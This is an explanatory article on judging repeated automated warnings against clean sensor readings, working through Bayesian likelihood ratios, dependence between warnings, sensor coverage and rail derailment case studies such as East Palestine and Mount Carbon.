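# How operators should weigh repeated automated warnings against sensors that show no fault

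## Warnings, sensors and the operator's choices

Automated warning systems monitor aircraft, hospital patients, chemical plants and industrial machines, and alert a person when some measure of danger crosses a limit. All of these systems miss some real faults and raise some false alarms, so a human operator usually makes the final decision. The operator often has other evidence, such as gauges, a second set of sensors or a colleague who can walk over and look.

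Automated warnings and sensor or inspection results usually agree. The difficult case is when the automated system that estimates risk and issues warnings (the assessor) keeps reporting high risk while sensor data or an inspection shows no fault (a clean reading). The warning may be false, or there may be a real fault of a kind the sensors cannot detect.

An operator can comply with a warning, for example by shutting the machine down, override it and carry on, or cross-check it against other data before acting. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) set out roughly these options in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* and describe the choice as a two-stage decision. Operators immediately act on a warning they think is very likely right and ignore one they think is very likely wrong. They check only when they are less sure, because checking takes time from other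 work. For some warnings, such as the paper's examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in the cockpit, there is no other data to check.

A fourth option is to take a limited protective action while the check goes on, such as slowing the machine, isolating a tank or keeping people out of a room. This reduces the harm if the warning turns out to be true. Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, describes a hazard warning as a signal that may call for intervention or closer monitoring, which allows for this option.

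### What one warning is worth

Two rates describe an assessor's performance. The hit rate is the share of real faults for which it warns, and the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases in which it warns. Both are conditional on the machine's true state, which the operator does not know. An operator who receives a warning wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a fault exists given a warning. When the assessor is silent, the operator wants the negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no fault given the silence.

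Take a compressor that has a 1% chance of a fault on any occasion when the assessor examines it. The assessor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. Over 10,000 such occasions the expected counts are:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 warnings, 90 are true and 495 are false, so the positive predictive value is 15.4%. The negative predictive value is 99.9%.

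The same sum is quicker in odds, which also make it easier to add further evidence. Odds set the chance of a fault against the chance of no fault, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if there is a fault than if there is none. For a warning, it is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

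odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 0.90/0.05 = 1/99 × 18 = 18/99

Odds of 18 to 99 are a probability of 18/(18 + 99), or 15.4%. The absence of a warning is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. It lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%.

A likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence. The warning has made a fault about fifteen times as probable, but a fault is still unlikely because the base rate, which is how common faults are before any warning, was so low. This is the base-rate effect. The same warning would raise the probability of a fault to 67% if 10% of the occasions involved one, but only to 1.8% if 0.1% did.

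Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that most collision alarms in cars would be false because collisions are rare, even though engineers had built the alarms with high hit rates and low false alarm rates. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found the same for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds for issuing a warning. For even half of the compressor's warnings to be true at a 1% fault rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99. With the hit rate still at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

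People are bad at working out a detector's predictive values in their heads, so it helps to give them the figures. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 students steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector scanned the drones' images for threats. Some students knew the detector's predictive values, which are the chances that an alarm or a silence is correct. Others knew its hit rate and its rate of correct silences, but not the base rate they would have needed to work out the predictive values. Even at the less reliable of its two settings, the detector was right in 92% of its silences. When it was silent, students who knew the predictive values trusted it without checking 84% of the time, which was close to the ideal. Those who knew the hit rate did so only 38% of the time and scored lower overall. The gain came from silences, since the type of information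 made no significant difference to how often students obeyed an alarm without checking.

Published figures need care for a similar reason. "False alarm rate" sometimes means the share of warnings that are false, which for the compressor is 84.6%, not 5%. Meteorologists call that share the false alarm ratio. The two measures are easy to confuse. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, Barnes and colleagues (2009) corrected their own work on the distinction because they had laid out the table of forecasts and events the opposite way round from standard practice.

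A false alarm rate also means little until one knows what counts as a case. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a paper on alerting drivers to hidden hazards, set limits on false alarms of 1%, 2% and 5% of time windows. Those limits came to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The hourly figures are rough because the test had only about six minutes of hazard-free recording, so a single alarm counts for nearly ten an hour. For the compressor, a 5% rate produces about one false alarm a week if the assessor runs once per eight-hour shift, but about seventy a day if it runs every minute.

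### Moving the threshold

Designers can always reduce false alarms by accepting more missed faults. A typical assessor combines its data into a score and warns when the score passes a threshold. Faulty machines tend to score higher than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a worn but sound machine can outscore one in the early stages of failure. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more healthy machines, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better data or a better algorithm, so that the ranges overlap less.

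Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, compared two settings of a simulated cockpit alert for nearby aircraft. The lower threshold raised the hit rate from 78% to 91% and the false alarm rate from 29% to 47%. The likelihood ratio for an alert fell from 2.7 to 1.9, so each alert was weaker evidence of a conflict. The ratio for silence fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so silence was considerably stronger evidence that there was no conflict.

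The best setting depends on the costs of the two errors as well as on the base rate. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard result from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. The assessor should warn whenever the likelihood ratio of its data exceeds

(1 − P)/P × U

where P is the base rate and U is the extra cost of a false alarm (compared with a correct silence) divided by the extra cost of a miss (compared with a hit). For the compressor the first factor is 99. If a missed fault costs 99 times as much as a needless warning, the whole expression equals 1, and the assessor should warn on any evidence that tips towards a fault at all. Unless it discriminates extremely well, most of its warnings will then be false, and the design will still be correct. Wickens and Colcombe report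 that designers do typically set thresholds low, on the assumption that misses cost more.

One could instead raise the threshold until nearly every warning is true. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies the same arithmetic to systems that flag suspects, treats that extreme as mainly theoretical, because a system with such a high threshold flags hardly anybody, guilty or innocent.

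The discussion so far treats the assessor as if it worked alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the automated monitor and the human as one detection system, in which both receive noisy and partly overlapping information. They found that the best threshold for the pair differs from the best threshold for the monitor alone, and depends on how much other work the human has. Wickens and Colcombe take this analysis to favour fairly high thresholds, because people start to ignore an alarm that is often false. In their own experiment, however, student pilots complied less readily with the lower threshold but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. More than half of the passing aircraft in that experiment were on a conflict course, so the result may not apply to faults that occur 1% of the time.

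### Warnings in daily use

Operators also change the base rate. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, point out that a good operator prevents many of the events that should trigger a warning. The assessor then has fewer faults to find but still raises false alarms on healthy cases at the same rate, so a larger share of its warnings is false. If better maintenance halved the compressor's fault rate to 0.5%, the positive predictive value would drop from 15.4% to 8.3% with no change in the assessor. Meyer and Bitan demonstrated the effect in an experiment on a process control task. A conscientious crew may see a growing share of warnings prove false and conclude that the assessor has deteriorated, when the cause is their own good work. A predictive value from one site is also a poor guide to another site with a different fault rate.

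The share of false warnings in the field can be far higher than the compressor's. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined the short-term conflict alerts in a West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. These alerts are a last line of defence, warning that two aircraft are about to come too close. Three controllers, two with more than 20 years' experience, reviewed all 315 alerts and judged 313 false. That is 99.4% (the paper prints 99.9% and 99.99%), which leaves a positive predictive value of 0.6%.

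The rarity of real conflicts explains only part of this. Duplicate tracks caused 258 of the false alerts. The system failed to match an aircraft's radar position with the position it broadcast, and in most of these cases it treated one aircraft as two at the same spot. Fixing that defect would have removed four fifths of the alerts. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart, and Diack and colleagues attributed these mainly to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left the airspace.

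The study cannot give a hit rate or a false alarm rate in the strict sense, because nobody counted the safe encounters that set off no alert, and no actual incident occurred during the period for the system to detect or miss. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it. The other seven suppressed the alerts because there were so many. This is close to alarm fatigue, the term in the medical and industrial literature for slower or missing responses after many false or unimportant alarms.

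### Compliance, reliance and trust

An operator can respond well to a warning system's alarms and badly to its silences, or the reverse. Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting as a warning demands, from reliance, which is taking no action while the system is silent. The distinction goes back to work from 2001. For example, a cockpit light may warn of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who deals with the ice when the light comes on is complying, and one who leaves the carburettor alone while the light is off is relying. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite several studies that support this and several in which false alarms reduced both.

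The threshold formula also shows how strongly an operator should respond to a warning, because a warning changes how much other evidence the operator needs before treating the machine as faulty. Suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Without an assessor, the compressor's operator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, from gauges, sound, smell or any other source. The required ratio falls to 5.5 after a warning and rises to about 940 after a silence. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people shifted their standards in the right direction but by less than they should have. People also kept responding to aids that carried no information.

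Those are failures of trust calibration, which means matching trust in a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to automation bias, where a person follows an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions. A crew that feels much the same about a mediocre assessor and an excellent one has poor resolution. A crew whose trust is specific might believe the assessor about bearing wear but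 doubt it about gas leaks.

How much harm bad calibration does depends on how well the operator could do alone. Meyer and Kuchar measure each party's sensitivity as the difference between its average scores with and without a fault, in standard deviations. An operator and an aid with a sensitivity of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. With an aid whose sensitivity is 2, the same operator can reach at most about 2.06, so the operator can add almost nothing and may do much worse by overruling the aid. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the operator and the aid draw on independent information. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports this problem in a laboratory experiment, where participants who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it.

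Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration requires someone who can tell whether the system's output was correct and a decision whose options and goals are already settled. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but argue that researchers have applied it far beyond them. Whether a compressor has a fault is a fairly well-defined problem, since engineers can in principle take the machine apart and check. But an ordinary inspection can miss a fault, so a crew that treats every unconfirmed warning as false will count some correct warnings as false and end up trusting the assessor less than it deserves.

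### What "high-risk" can mean

The compressor's warning means that the assessor's estimate of the chance of a fault has crossed a threshold. Other assessors use "high-risk" for a fault with severe consequences, however improbable, or for probability multiplied by consequence. These three measures can rank the same machines differently. If a real fault in the compressor would cost £20,000 to repair, the 15.4% chance of a fault after its warning gives an expected loss of about £3,100. A pressure vessel with a 0.2% chance of a rupture that would cost £5 million has an expected loss of £10,000. The compressor ranks higher by probability, but the vessel ranks higher by consequence and by expected loss.

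Whether a clean reading contradicts the warning depends on which meaning of "high-risk" applies. Sensor readings are evidence about how likely a failure is. If an assessor rates the vessel high-risk because a rupture would kill people, a clean reading may lower the estimated probability of a rupture, but it doesn't change how severe one would be, so the warning and the reading can both be right.

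Even a label that is meant to show probability may track it poorly. Some systems grade their alerts, with stronger signals meant for more probable dangers. In the first experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, the cockpit display showed red for a predicted conflict with another aircraft and amber for passages that were hard to judge. Amber appeared in 10 of the 47 conflicts and 11 of the 36 harmless passages, so it was, if anything, weak evidence that the other aircraft would pass safely.

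## What a repeated warning adds to the first

After a single warning, the compressor has a 15.4% chance of a fault. If the assessor runs again an hour later and warns again, the second warning strengthens the case for a fault only if it might not have appeared if the machine were sound.

At one extreme, the runs have nothing in common except the true state of the machine. Whatever produced one false alarm has gone by the next run, so each warning brings its full likelihood ratio of 18:

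1/99 × 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832/99

Those odds correspond to a 98.3% probability of a fault. At the other extreme, whatever set off the first warning is certain to set off the rest, whether it was a real fault or something else, such as a badly wired sensor. The repeats then have a probability of 1 with or without a fault, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a fault is still 15.4% after three warnings.

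Many assessors probably fall between the two. Suppose another warning follows with probability 0.95 if there is a fault and, because most false alarms come from a lasting condition, 0.80 if there is none. Each repeat then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and three warnings give a 20.4% probability of a fault.

| Warnings in a row | Independent | Partly dependent | One persistent cause |
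|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 46.1% | 15.4% |

In the partly dependent case, a fault is still slightly less likely than not even after ten warnings in a row. An operator learns more if the second run gives no warning than if it repeats the first. The second run gives no warning with probability 0.05 if there is a fault and 0.20 if there is none, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the probability of a fault from 15.4% to 4.3%.

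### The rule for dependent warnings

Let F stand for a fault, N for no fault, and W1, W2 and so on for successive warnings. The likelihood ratio of a run of n warnings is

P(W1 | F)/P(W1 | N) × P(W2 | W1, F)/P(W2 | W1, N) × … × P(Wn | W1 … Wn−1, F)/P(Wn | W1 … Wn−1, N)

Each fraction is the probability that a faulty machine produces the next warning, divided by the probability that a sound machine does. Both probabilities are for machines that have already produced the earlier warnings. If those earlier warnings change neither probability, every fraction for the compressor equals 18.

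Statisticians call repeated warnings conditionally independent if one warning does not change the chance of the next among faulty machines, and likewise among sound ones. Such warnings can still be correlated across all machines, as they must be if real faults set them off.

Repeated warnings are much weaker evidence of a fault if false alarms on fault-free machines are even slightly dependent on one another. Suppose that in one fault-free case in 1,000 a lasting error makes the compressor's assessor warn on every run, and that all its other false alarms are independent. The lasting error accounts for only 2% of single false alarms, so nobody would notice it in the overall 5% false-alarm rate. But three chance false alarms in a row are much rarer than one in 1,000, so the lasting error causes nearly nine in ten runs of three false alarms. The probability of a fault after three warnings is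 then 86.8%, compared with 98.3% under full independence, and a fourth warning leaves it at 86.8%.

Engineers who combine reports from several detectors use the same rule, since one assessor reporting three times poses the same mathematical problem as three detectors reporting once each. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) gives the optimal test as a likelihood ratio for the whole set of yes-or-no decisions. If the decisions are conditionally independent, their individual ratios multiply, so the logarithms add and the test reduces to a weighted sum in which more reliable detectors get more weight. Introductions to the subject tend to start by assuming conditional independence. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), for example, opens with a simplified model whose observations are independent given the true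 state.

Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* that sensors' decisions are often correlated in practice, because the sensors observe the same phenomenon or share transmission channels. The optimal rule for combining the decisions then requires their joint probabilities, which engineers generally do not have in advance. Simple substitutes such as a majority vote can fall far short of the optimum when the dependence is complex. Their method builds the joint probabilities from pairs of sensors, using functions called copulas that link separate distributions, but it needs plenty of data.

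Earlier work cited in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) describes the dependence with correlation coefficients for pairs, triples and larger groups. In the partly dependent case, if the assessor's overall rates stay the same from run to run, two successive warnings have a correlation of 0.79 among sound compressors and 0.50 among faulty ones. Describing ten runs fully would take more than a thousand coefficients for each state of the machine.

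An operator who only wants to know how likely a fault is after three warnings in a row can count past runs of three and calculate the share that ended in a confirmed fault, without estimating a correlation. In the partly dependent case, 10,000 starting occasions would produce about 81 such runs from faulty machines and 317 from sound ones, so 20.4% of the runs would come from faulty machines.

### Where the dependence comes from

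Several warnings can share one cause, much as several failures can. Safety engineers call a single defect or input that produces several failures a "common cause." In its plant risk models, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for groups of components with a high potential for failing together, usually those alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

A latched alarm stays on until someone resets it, even if the condition that tripped it has gone, so seeing it again at seven and eight o'clock adds nothing to seeing it at six. Repeated warnings add little more when they come from an assessor that runs every hour and averages the last 24 hours of data. Successive runs share 23 hours of data, so one burst of electrical noise can trigger a warning on every run until it drops out of the 24-hour window.

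New readings do not help if the instrument is inaccurate. When a temperature sensor drifts upwards, each run uses a new reading that is too high. The warnings persist and may become more severe, so the drift can look like a worsening fault.

The instruments may be fine and the assessor's model of the machine wrong. Suppose a crew fits the compressor with a more powerful motor and nobody updates the settings. Normal vibration at full load now looks excessive, and the warning comes back every time the load rises. Because it clears in between, the crew could easily take each return for a fresh confirmation. (Repeated outputs of one AI model can share an error in a similar way.)

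Several alarms can also come from one sensor. A vibration alarm, a bearing-wear alarm and a low "machine health" score may appear on the screen together. If they all use the same accelerometer, a loose mounting bolt can cause all three, so the operator should count the sensors involved rather than the alarms.

### What makes a repeat informative

A reset clears a latched alarm, and it also clears a contaminated data window if the crew waits long enough for new data to replace the old. It does not correct a drifting sensor or a wrong setting. To check for those, the crew needs to make a change that would remove the suspected error but leave a real fault in place, such as installing a new sensor or running at a different load.

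Suppose the crew fits a new temperature sensor and judges that the warning would return 90% of the time if there is a fault but only 20% if there is none. If the warning returns, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability of a fault rises from 15.4% to 45%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 2.2%. The 90% and 20% are guesses, but by making even rough guesses the crew has to state in advance what each result would mean.

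A second detector of another type can add more than many repeats from the first, even if it is mediocre. One with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20% has a likelihood ratio of 3. If its errors are independent of the assessor's, its warning would raise the compressor's probability of a fault from 15.4% to 35%. Matching that increase would take more than six repeats in the partly dependent case. Different types of detector can still share causes of error. For example, a heavy load may make a healthy machine both hotter and louder.

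A rising measurement is a different kind of evidence from a repeated warning. A plain alarm discards this information because it gives the same message whether a reading is just over the limit or twice the limit. Suppose a sound compressor's readings scatter around a fixed level, which may be too high because of some constant error. The six possible orders of three readings are then equally likely, so the readings rise steadily one time in six. If a real fault produces a steady rise 90% of the time, the rise has a likelihood ratio of 5.4, enough to raise the probability of a fault from 15.4% to about 50%. With four readings, there are 24 possible orders, and the same 90% gives a ratio of 21.6.

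The calculation fails if something harmless, such as sensor drift, a warming day or a rising load, pushes the readings steadily upwards. Comparing the part with a similar one under the same conditions rules out some of these explanations. A jump far beyond the usual scatter is also much stronger evidence of a fault than three readings that happen to creep upwards.

A very long run of warnings can even be evidence against a fault. If a real fault of the suspected kind has a 50% chance of breaking the compressor each month, the compressor has a 1 in 64 chance of surviving six months with it. If the warning has repeated for six months and the machine still runs normally, the probability of that fault is about 0.3%. This argument depends on how well the crew knows how quickly such faults develop, and it may be worthless for a slow crack.

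### East Palestine, 2023

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials, and an evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days.

Railroads look for failing bearings with infrared detectors beside the track. These measure how much hotter each bearing is than the outside air, typically 20 to 25°F for a healthy one. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) lists the last 11 readings for the bearing that failed. The first nine, over about five hours, were 44, 41, 40, 43, 25, 21, 27, 43 and 38°F. The reading was 103°F at Salem at 8:13 pm, and 253°F at East Palestine, 19 miles further on and 39 minutes later.

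Norfolk Southern's system radioed a critical alarm to the crew only when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. The Salem reading was about half that, and below the 170°F level for a lesser "warm" alarm. But the readings from the previous nine detectors had all fallen within a 23-degree range, and Salem's was 65 degrees above the ninth. Normal variation between readings would hardly ever produce such a jump. An error at the Salem detector could have, but later calibration tests showed that it was working as intended.

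The system detected the jump and sent a "temperature spike" alert to a monitoring desk. One analyst, working from home, staffed that desk for the whole network. The analyst was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains and did not notice the alert. Company procedures for a spike called for the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but set no deadline and required no inspection. A different alert, for a bearing that ran hot across several detectors, did require an inspection. The bearing passed only one more detector before it failed. That detector's alarm reached the crew, who were already braking for a red signal, about a minute before the derailment.

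The regulator concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing in time if the spike alert had required them to stop and inspect the train. It also said the desk's staffing may have contributed.

The six biggest railroads later agreed to stop trains for any bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature and to space detectors 15 miles apart on average. According to Fortune (2024), neither step would probably have changed the outcome. The readings support this for the new threshold, since Salem's was well below 170°F and East Palestine's was above both the old and new limits. The effect of the spacing is less clear. If the temperature rose steadily between the two readings, it passed 170°F about nine miles after Salem, so a detector in the second half of the gap might have given the crew several more minutes. But an average spacing of 15 miles does not guarantee a detector there.

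Temperature is also a late sign of this kind of failure. A security camera at Salem, which the railroad had no access to, filmed fire and sparks from the bearing as the detector recorded 103°F. Fortune reported that heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside of the axle, where detectors can measure it. The readings therefore lagged behind the fault, which is a reason to act on the first large jump rather than wait for a second.

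The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2024) recommends separate thresholds for single readings and for series of readings on the same bearing. It also recommends that railroads combine different types of detector and share data when a car moves to another company's track, because the receiving railroad otherwise cannot see a trend that began elsewhere. The agency thought better analysis of the detector data, or better decisions based on it, might have prevented at least three of five other accidents that investigators suspected were caused by burnt bearings.

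### West Virginia, 2015

The signal that preceded a derailment near Mount Carbon, West Virginia, was much easier to explain away. On 16 February 2015, a CSX train carrying crude oil derailed on a broken rail. Twenty tank cars released about 362,300 gallons of oil, and a fire burned for four days. The rail broke because of a vertical split head, a crack that runs lengthwise through the top of the rail.

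A contractor had tested that stretch twice with ultrasonic and induction equipment, on 17 December 2014 and 12 January 2015. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Addressing Rail Head Surface Conditions Identified during the Internal Rail Inspection Process* (2015), both tests gave indications at the exact point where the train later derailed, and the second was "similar but more significant". Each time, the equipment operator looked out of the test vehicle's window and attributed the indication to "dirty rail", apparently meaning something on the surface that could explain it. Nobody examined the spot on the ground or tested it by hand.

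The operator's explanation had some basis, since surface damage, heavy lubricant and debris do interfere with ultrasonic tests. Surface damage would still be there 26 days later, so a second indication at the same spot did little to distinguish it from a crack. In the terms used for the compressor, the second indication had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The growth of the indication was some evidence of a crack, though perhaps not much by itself. If a surface condition is equally likely to give a stronger or weaker response the second time, and a spreading crack gives a stronger one nine times in ten, the growth has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of a crack. There was only one earlier test for comparison here, whereas at East Palestine nine earlier readings showed how large the jump was. The agency recommended further work on technology that would let operators compare successive tests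 as they run them.

Examining the rail on foot would have been far more useful than either test result. The agency found that the surface condition could not account for the whole response, and it believes that a visual examination, a hand test or both would have revealed the crack on 12 January. Suspecting a dirty rail was itself a reason to examine it, because a surface bad enough to produce a false indication may also have been bad enough to hide a real defect. Under federal rules, an operator who doubts a test because of the rail's surface should record the test as invalid. The track owner must then test the rail properly, limit trains to 25 mph until someone does, or replace the rail.

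### Tests for independence

The compressor operator can often find out fairly quickly whether a repeated warning is new evidence. Each test in the table checks something that would differ between a lasting error and a real fault.

| Test | Result that suggests a lasting error | Result that suggests a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the assessor's scores behind each warning | The scores are identical to the last digit, so the alarm is latched or the input has frozen | The scores vary around a high level or climb |
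| Reset the alarm and wait until new data fill the whole window | The warning stays off | The warning returns |
| Swap the sensor with one from a healthy machine of the same type | The warning moves to the other machine | The warning stays with the compressor |
| Change the load or speed | The warning appears only in conditions that the model handles badly | The warning persists across conditions |
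| Check similar machines | They all began to warn after the same software update or change in the weather | Only the compressor warns |

None of these results is conclusive. A crack may show only under load, for example, so a warning that vanishes at low speed does not prove the model is wrong. A warning that stays with the compressor after the swap rules out a sensor fault but not a wrong setting. Before any of these tests, the operator should trace each alarm to its sensors, because two alarms with the same input count as one.

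Old records allow a more general check of whether the compressor's false alarms are independent. If they are, a false alarm should be followed by another on the next run only 5% of the time. If the log shows that four or more of 20 false alarms were followed by another, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce that result less than 2% of the time. The share of false alarms that repeated is also a direct estimate of the denominator (0.80 in the partly dependent case) of the likelihood ratio for a repeat.

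The same approach works for several detectors on one machine. Reliability engineers use alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component of a group, exactly two, and so on. A crew can keep the same tally for false alarms. If three detectors are independent and each has a false alarm rate of 5%, fewer than one false-alarm event in 1,000 should involve all three. If several of the last hundred events involved all three, that is good evidence of a common cause, and agreement between those detectors deserves much less weight than it would if their errors were independent.

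These tallies are inaccurate if crews have logged real but unconfirmed faults as false alarms. Real faults tend to trigger repeated warnings, so mislabelling them makes false alarms look more persistent than they are, and the crew will give repeated warnings too little weight.

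## What a clean sensor reading proves

When the compressor's assessor issues a warning, the crew may check the gauges and find them all normal. Normal readings make a fault less likely only to the extent that the gauges would have shown it. The coverage of a sensor or inspection is the share of relevant faults it would reveal, and it varies by type of fault. A pressure gauge might show nearly every serious leak but no cracks.

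The likelihood ratio of a clean reading is

(1 − coverage) / (share of fault-free cases that give a clean reading)

Suppose the compressor's sensors detect 80% of faults and give a clean reading in 95% of fault-free cases. A clean reading is then 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, times as likely with a fault as without one. The odds of a fault after one warning are 18/99, and a clean reading lowers them to 18/99 × 0.21, which is a 3.7% probability.

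Over 10,000 occasions, the assessor warned 585 times, 90 of them for real faults. The sensors would give clean readings for 18 of those 90 faults and for about 470 of the 495 false alarms, so 18 of the 488 clean readings would hide a fault. The probability of a fault after a warning and a clean reading is therefore about 3.7%, still nearly four times the 1% that applied before the warning. The sensors would need a coverage of about 95% to bring it back to 1%.

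The table gives the probability of a fault after a clean reading, for sensors with three levels of coverage.

| Warnings | Before the reading | Coverage 10% | Coverage 80% | Coverage 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15.4% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Three, partly dependent | 20.4% | 19.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Three, independent | 98.3% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 38.3% |

With 80% coverage, the chance of a fault after three warnings and a clean reading can be 92.5% if the warnings were independent, or 5.1% if they were not. The operator sees the same screen in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know whether the warnings were independent cannot tell whether a fault is still likely after the clean reading.

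All these figures assume that the assessor and the sensors err independently. The sensors must miss 20% of faults whether or not the assessor has warned, and a sound machine that triggers a false alarm must be no more likely than other sound machines to show an abnormal reading. After a single warning, the first condition matters little. The sensors miss 20 of the 100 faults and the assessor misses 10, so the assessor must have warned of between 10 and 20 of the faults the sensors missed. This puts the probability of a fault between 2.1% and 4.1%. The second condition can matter more. A heavy load might trigger the assessor and also make a sound compressor run hot. If only 60% of false alarms came with a clean reading, the ratio would be 0.33 and the probability 5.7%.

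Checking the same sensors again may add no information. If they missed faults purely by chance, a second clean reading would lower the probability of a fault from 3.7% to 0.8%. But if the faults they miss are ones they cannot register, the second reading will also be clean and the probability will stay at about 3.7%. A clean reading from a different instrument would lower it to 2.0%, if that instrument detects half of the faults the sensors miss and reads clean on 95% of sound machines.

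Sensor coverage is hard to estimate from a crew's own records. Crews rarely confirm a fault that nobody can see, so a list of confirmed faults overstates coverage. A list of breakdowns understates it because the list omits faults that the sensors caught in time. A crew will get a better estimate by using both lists and checking what the sensors showed when each warning came.

### Present faults and future ones

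Some automated warnings report a fault that already exists. Others predict that a part will fail within days or weeks, often from changes too slight for any gauge to pick out. A clean sensor reading is evidence against a warning of an existing fault, but it is roughly what operators would expect to see if a prediction of future failure is correct.

Suppose the compressor's sensors would show only 10% of faults that are still developing. The likelihood ratio of a clean reading is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. After three partly dependent warnings, a clean reading lowers the probability of a developing fault only from 20.4% to 19.5%. For a fully developed fault, it would lower the probability to 5.1%. If the crew cannot tell which of the two kinds of fault the warnings indicate, and thinks them equally likely, the sensors have an average 45% chance of showing the fault, and a clean reading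 lowers its probability to about 13%.

According to a safety advisory in the Federal Register (2023), some railway bearings with fairly large defects run at normal temperatures for tens of thousands of miles. Others deteriorate so fast that the heat can weaken an axle within a few minutes. A trackside temperature detector is therefore poor at detecting defects in general, even if it is good at finding bearings that are already overheating. Visual inspection is also of limited use, since bearings are sealed and often show no outward sign of trouble.

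A prediction also needs a time limit to be testable. If the assessor forecasts a failure within 30 days, a clean inspection on the second day is only weak evidence against the forecast. Thirty days of normal running would be much stronger evidence, unless the crew had delayed the failure by reducing the load.

### How a clean reading can mislead

A sensor may show no fault because it measures the wrong quantity. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) compared track inspection methods in the field. At one spot, inspectors noticed that water had washed away the stone under the track, apparently because a drainage pipe had come apart. The automated system did not flag the spot because it measures the position and shape of the rails, which had not yet shifted enough to register.

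An inspection can also look for the right fault but in the wrong place. On 6 February 1999, a Canadian National freight train derailed at Neswabin, Ontario, after a bearing burnt out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R99T0031* describes how crews of other trains inspected the train three times in its last 41 miles, watching it pass and seeing no defects. Deep snow had kept all the crews on the north side of the track. The failing bearing was on the south side, so the three clean inspections gave the railway almost no information about it.

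The last trackside station before the derailment reported hot bearings, hot wheels and dragging equipment, all around the axle that was failing. Its dragging-equipment detector had stopped three earlier trains whose crews found nothing, and the railway had taken that detector out of service. An employee at the control centre judged all the station's readings faulty, and the controller told the train to proceed. It derailed about seven miles further on, and a punctured tank car fed a fire that burned for days. The three fruitless stops were good evidence against the dragging-equipment detector but much weaker evidence against the heat sensors, which work by a different method. The previous station had also recorded that bearing as warm.

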